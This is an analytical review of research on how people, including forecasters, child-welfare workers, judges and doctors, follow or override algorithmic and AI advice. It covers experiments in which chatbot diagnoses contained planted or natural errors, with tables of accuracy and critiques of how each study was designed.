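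A second series of experiments tested a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast high school students' results on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people could use the model only by accepting its forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76 per cent did.

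The size of the permitted change made little difference. In a later experiment with 816 online volunteers, 71 per cent used the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 points, 71 per cent when the limit was 5 and 68 per cent when it was 2. When they couldn't adjust the forecasts, 47 per cent used it. All three groups that could adjust the forecasts were more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model.

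A tight limit on changes preserves nearly all of the formula's accuracy, but also its mistakes. If a typing error turns a student's 70 into 40, a counselor who notices the error can raise it only to 42. Dietvorst and colleagues also tried letting people change 10 of 20 forecasts by any amount, which allows such corrections. In one experiment these people did better than those who couldn't change anything, but in a larger one they did no better.

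### Lay people who follow advice and experts who discount it

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) resembles a varied-forecast study, but it varied the source of the advice instead of its content. In the first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, were shown an estimate of 163 pounds, and then estimated again. Half were told that the 163 pounds came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. The weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Participants who forecast the chart positions of songs also gave more weight to algorithms than to people (0.37 against 0.21), as did those who predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26).

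These results are more consistent with those of Dietvorst and colleagues than the titles of the two papers suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, and Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model make one preferred it or had no clear preference. The alternative to the algorithm also mattered. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose whose estimate would determine their pay, 88 per cent chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own.

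Their last experiment compared 301 online volunteers with 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the United States government, and made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the weight of a man in a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, including whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The professionals relied little on advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the volunteers'.

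Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate, but three events are a weak basis for that. The advice was also so uneven that discounting it was not obviously a mistake. The study scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). The advice scored 0.08 on the number of cars Tesla would sell and 0.42 on the British question. It scored 1.55 on whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack, because it put the chance at 12 per cent and sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline. Its average was 0.68, worse than the 0.5 that someone would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to all three questions.

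### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a computer score for calls to its child-welfare hotline, where workers decide whether the county should investigate the family. The score, from 1 to 20, summarised the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home or receive another call about a child in the family. If the removal score was 18 or more, the computer flagged the call, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

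Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault, discovered only later, made the computer read certain items in a family's records as zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the correct score and the one the workers had seen. This was not an experiment, but it showed professionals at work with forecasts that were wrong for a known reason, which the early override studies had not done.

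The workers used the score. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the calls it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. But their decisions followed the correct score more closely than the score on the screen. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

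The workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls and 57 per cent of those that the computer had flagged by mistake. The 9-point gap suggests that they noticed some of the mistakes, but we can't tell from the 57 per cent how many families they investigated because of the flag. Many of these families may have had a correct score just below the cut-off, and a worker might have wanted to investigate them anyway.

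The workers probably caught the low scores because they could still find the correct entries in the county's records after the fault had replaced them with zeros in the computer's data. A family's long history with the county was then a "broken leg", a relevant fact missing from the computer's data. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these workers had learned to make decisions before the score existed, and that people who start the job with a score in front of them may be less careful.

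The study has no independent measure of which children were in danger. The social workers who opened cases may have reacted to the same family histories as the hotline workers, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it seems.

Judges also see numerical risk scores and often depart from them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed the recommendations of the PSA, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, 70 per cent of the time. That figure includes cases in which the judge would have decided the same way without the score, and it doesn't show how many recommendations were wrong. The review also describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Facts that the algorithm had not used helped to predict these judges' decisions but not the others', which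 suggests that the better judges knew which facts to look at.

### Doctors and planted errors

Researchers who study doctors have tested this more directly by putting errors into the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

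| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

These differences are large, but they compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. Suppose that radiologists with no advice would have rated 65 per cent of the mammograms correctly. Then the least experienced group would have gained 15 points from right advice and lost 45 from wrong advice, and only the 45 points would measure the harm.

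The same problem affects the best-known trial with a chatbot, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, it randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a diagnosis from ChatGPT-4o for each. One group received the chatbot's recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

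One study varied the advice given to doctors on cases with known right answers. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, while those who received flawed advice on three cases and sound advice on three others averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with sound advice, its loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points.

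That is strong evidence that the chatbot's advice influenced the doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the result probably understates the effect on those who read its advice. But neither group worked without AI, so the trial can't separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

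A second trial with the same kind of cases, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the recommendation. Three other AI models supplied the ratings. The doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher.

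The ratings added a numerical forecast to a written one, and the doctors evidently used it. But planted errors may be unusually easy for such a system to catch, because the other models would probably not give the wrong diagnosis that a researcher swaps in. When ChatGPT itself gets a hard case wrong, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light.

### Trials that include doctors without advice

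In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with the model's own errors left in. Of these three groups, one saw a single diagnosis, another saw the five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

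Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Seeing a single diagnosis added 5 points and seeing a list added 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance. The researchers also counted how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The ranges in this table include answers with sound explanations and answers with faulty ones.

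| What GPT-4 showed | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was right | Same diagnosis when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

In most conditions, the radiologists told right advice from wrong fairly well. The list of five diagnoses misled them most. Its first diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, and in 3 of those the right one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

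The evidence comparing formats is weaker than the evidence comparing right and wrong advice. GPT-4 was wrong about 5 cases with the single diagnosis, 7 with the list and 4 with step-by-step reasoning, so each group saw only a few errors, and the errors differed between groups. The step-by-step version was also right more often, which explains part of its advantage. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, the advantage was no longer significant.

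Some of these radiologists may have reached GPT-4's wrong diagnosis by themselves. A Spanish trial measured how often doctors made the computer's mistake without seeing its answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and produced possible diagnoses, which the doctor could see in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

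When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56 per cent of consultations where they could see it and 39 per cent where they couldn't. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore have occurred without them. The advice could explain only the 17-point difference, which could be due to chance with so few doctors. Overall, the assistant helped the doctors include the right diagnosis among their top three, which they did in 75 per cent of consultations with it and 62 per cent without it. Both groups worked without reference books or the internet, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. One of the researchers works for the company that makes it.

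### Dermatologists who answered before they saw the advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The researchers recorded each doctor's own answer first, which is the most direct way to count how often doctors abandon their own judgement. After each question, the doctors saw an answer from CORA, an assistant built on Meta's freely downloadable model Llama-4 Scout, along with the passages it cited from its search of textbooks, guidelines and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

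The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The published counts also allow us to work out how they did when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

| | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing the advice | Doctors right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA was right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| CORA was wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

Wrong advice from CORA lowered the doctors' accuracy by 18 points, from 52 to 34 per cent. Without the answers the doctors gave before seeing the advice, the drop would have seemed to be 56 points, from 90 per cent when CORA was right to 34 per cent when it was wrong. Much of that gap exists because the questions CORA got wrong were harder for the doctors too.

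The doctors were right and CORA was wrong in 48 decisions, and the doctors gave up their answer in 17 of them. The doctors were wrong and CORA was right in 171 decisions, and they failed to switch in 61. They therefore missed more than three times as many right answers by keeping their own answer as by deferring to CORA. CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions, so the doctors as a group would have done better by accepting all its answers, as Goldberg's judges would have with his rule.

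Doctors accepted CORA's wrong answers much more often when they thought its citations supported them. Doctors who had the right answer changed it in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one passage supported CORA's wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when they thought none did. The citations were not assigned at random, though, so they may not have caused the whole difference. A doctor who was already unsure may have been more inclined both to read a passage as support and to change the answer.

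### Numbers, labels and written arguments

A base expectancy score comes without reasons. A parole board member can compare it with the file and accept, adjust or ignore it. A chatbot gives reasons and sometimes sources, which may expose a mistake or make it more convincing. In Spitzer's study, radiologists rejected most of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. In Chanda's study, dermatologists accepted most of the wrong answers that seemed to be backed by a source.

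The closest comparison between a chatbot and simpler computer advice also comes from dermatology. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran an override study like Chanda's, in which 223 dermatologists classified 24 images, first alone and then with an AI system's suggested classification. Right advice raised accuracy by 3 per cent and wrong advice lowered it by 7, while in Chanda's study the changes were 16 points up and 18 down. Dermatologists' accuracy therefore changed much less with a suggested classification than with a written answer that gave sources. But the tasks also differed, and a dermatologist may trust her own eyes about an image more than her memory of a textbook.

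*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung tissue with and without help from an AI system for images. They lost accuracy by adopting the system's errors in 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent of the total. By the same measure, Chanda's doctors gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one in 2.3 per cent of their decisions. Both percentages depend on how often the AI is wrong. Even doctors who copied every answer from a system that made one mistake in 500 would lose accuracy in no more than 0.2 per cent of cases.

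Experience seems to protect professionals from wrong advice, as it did to some extent with the mammograms. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that looked at right and wrong advice separately. Wrong advice often made doctors less accurate, but it misled experts and more self-confident people less.

Doctors' stated trust is a poorer guide to whether they will follow a forecast. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study in which most participants were nurses, people reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

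The same independence can make experts reject good advice, as the national security professionals did. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of disease in the lower oesophagus with help from an AI system. In 16 per cent of cases they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first judgement even though the computer agreed with it. Non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong first judgement after a correct suggestion.
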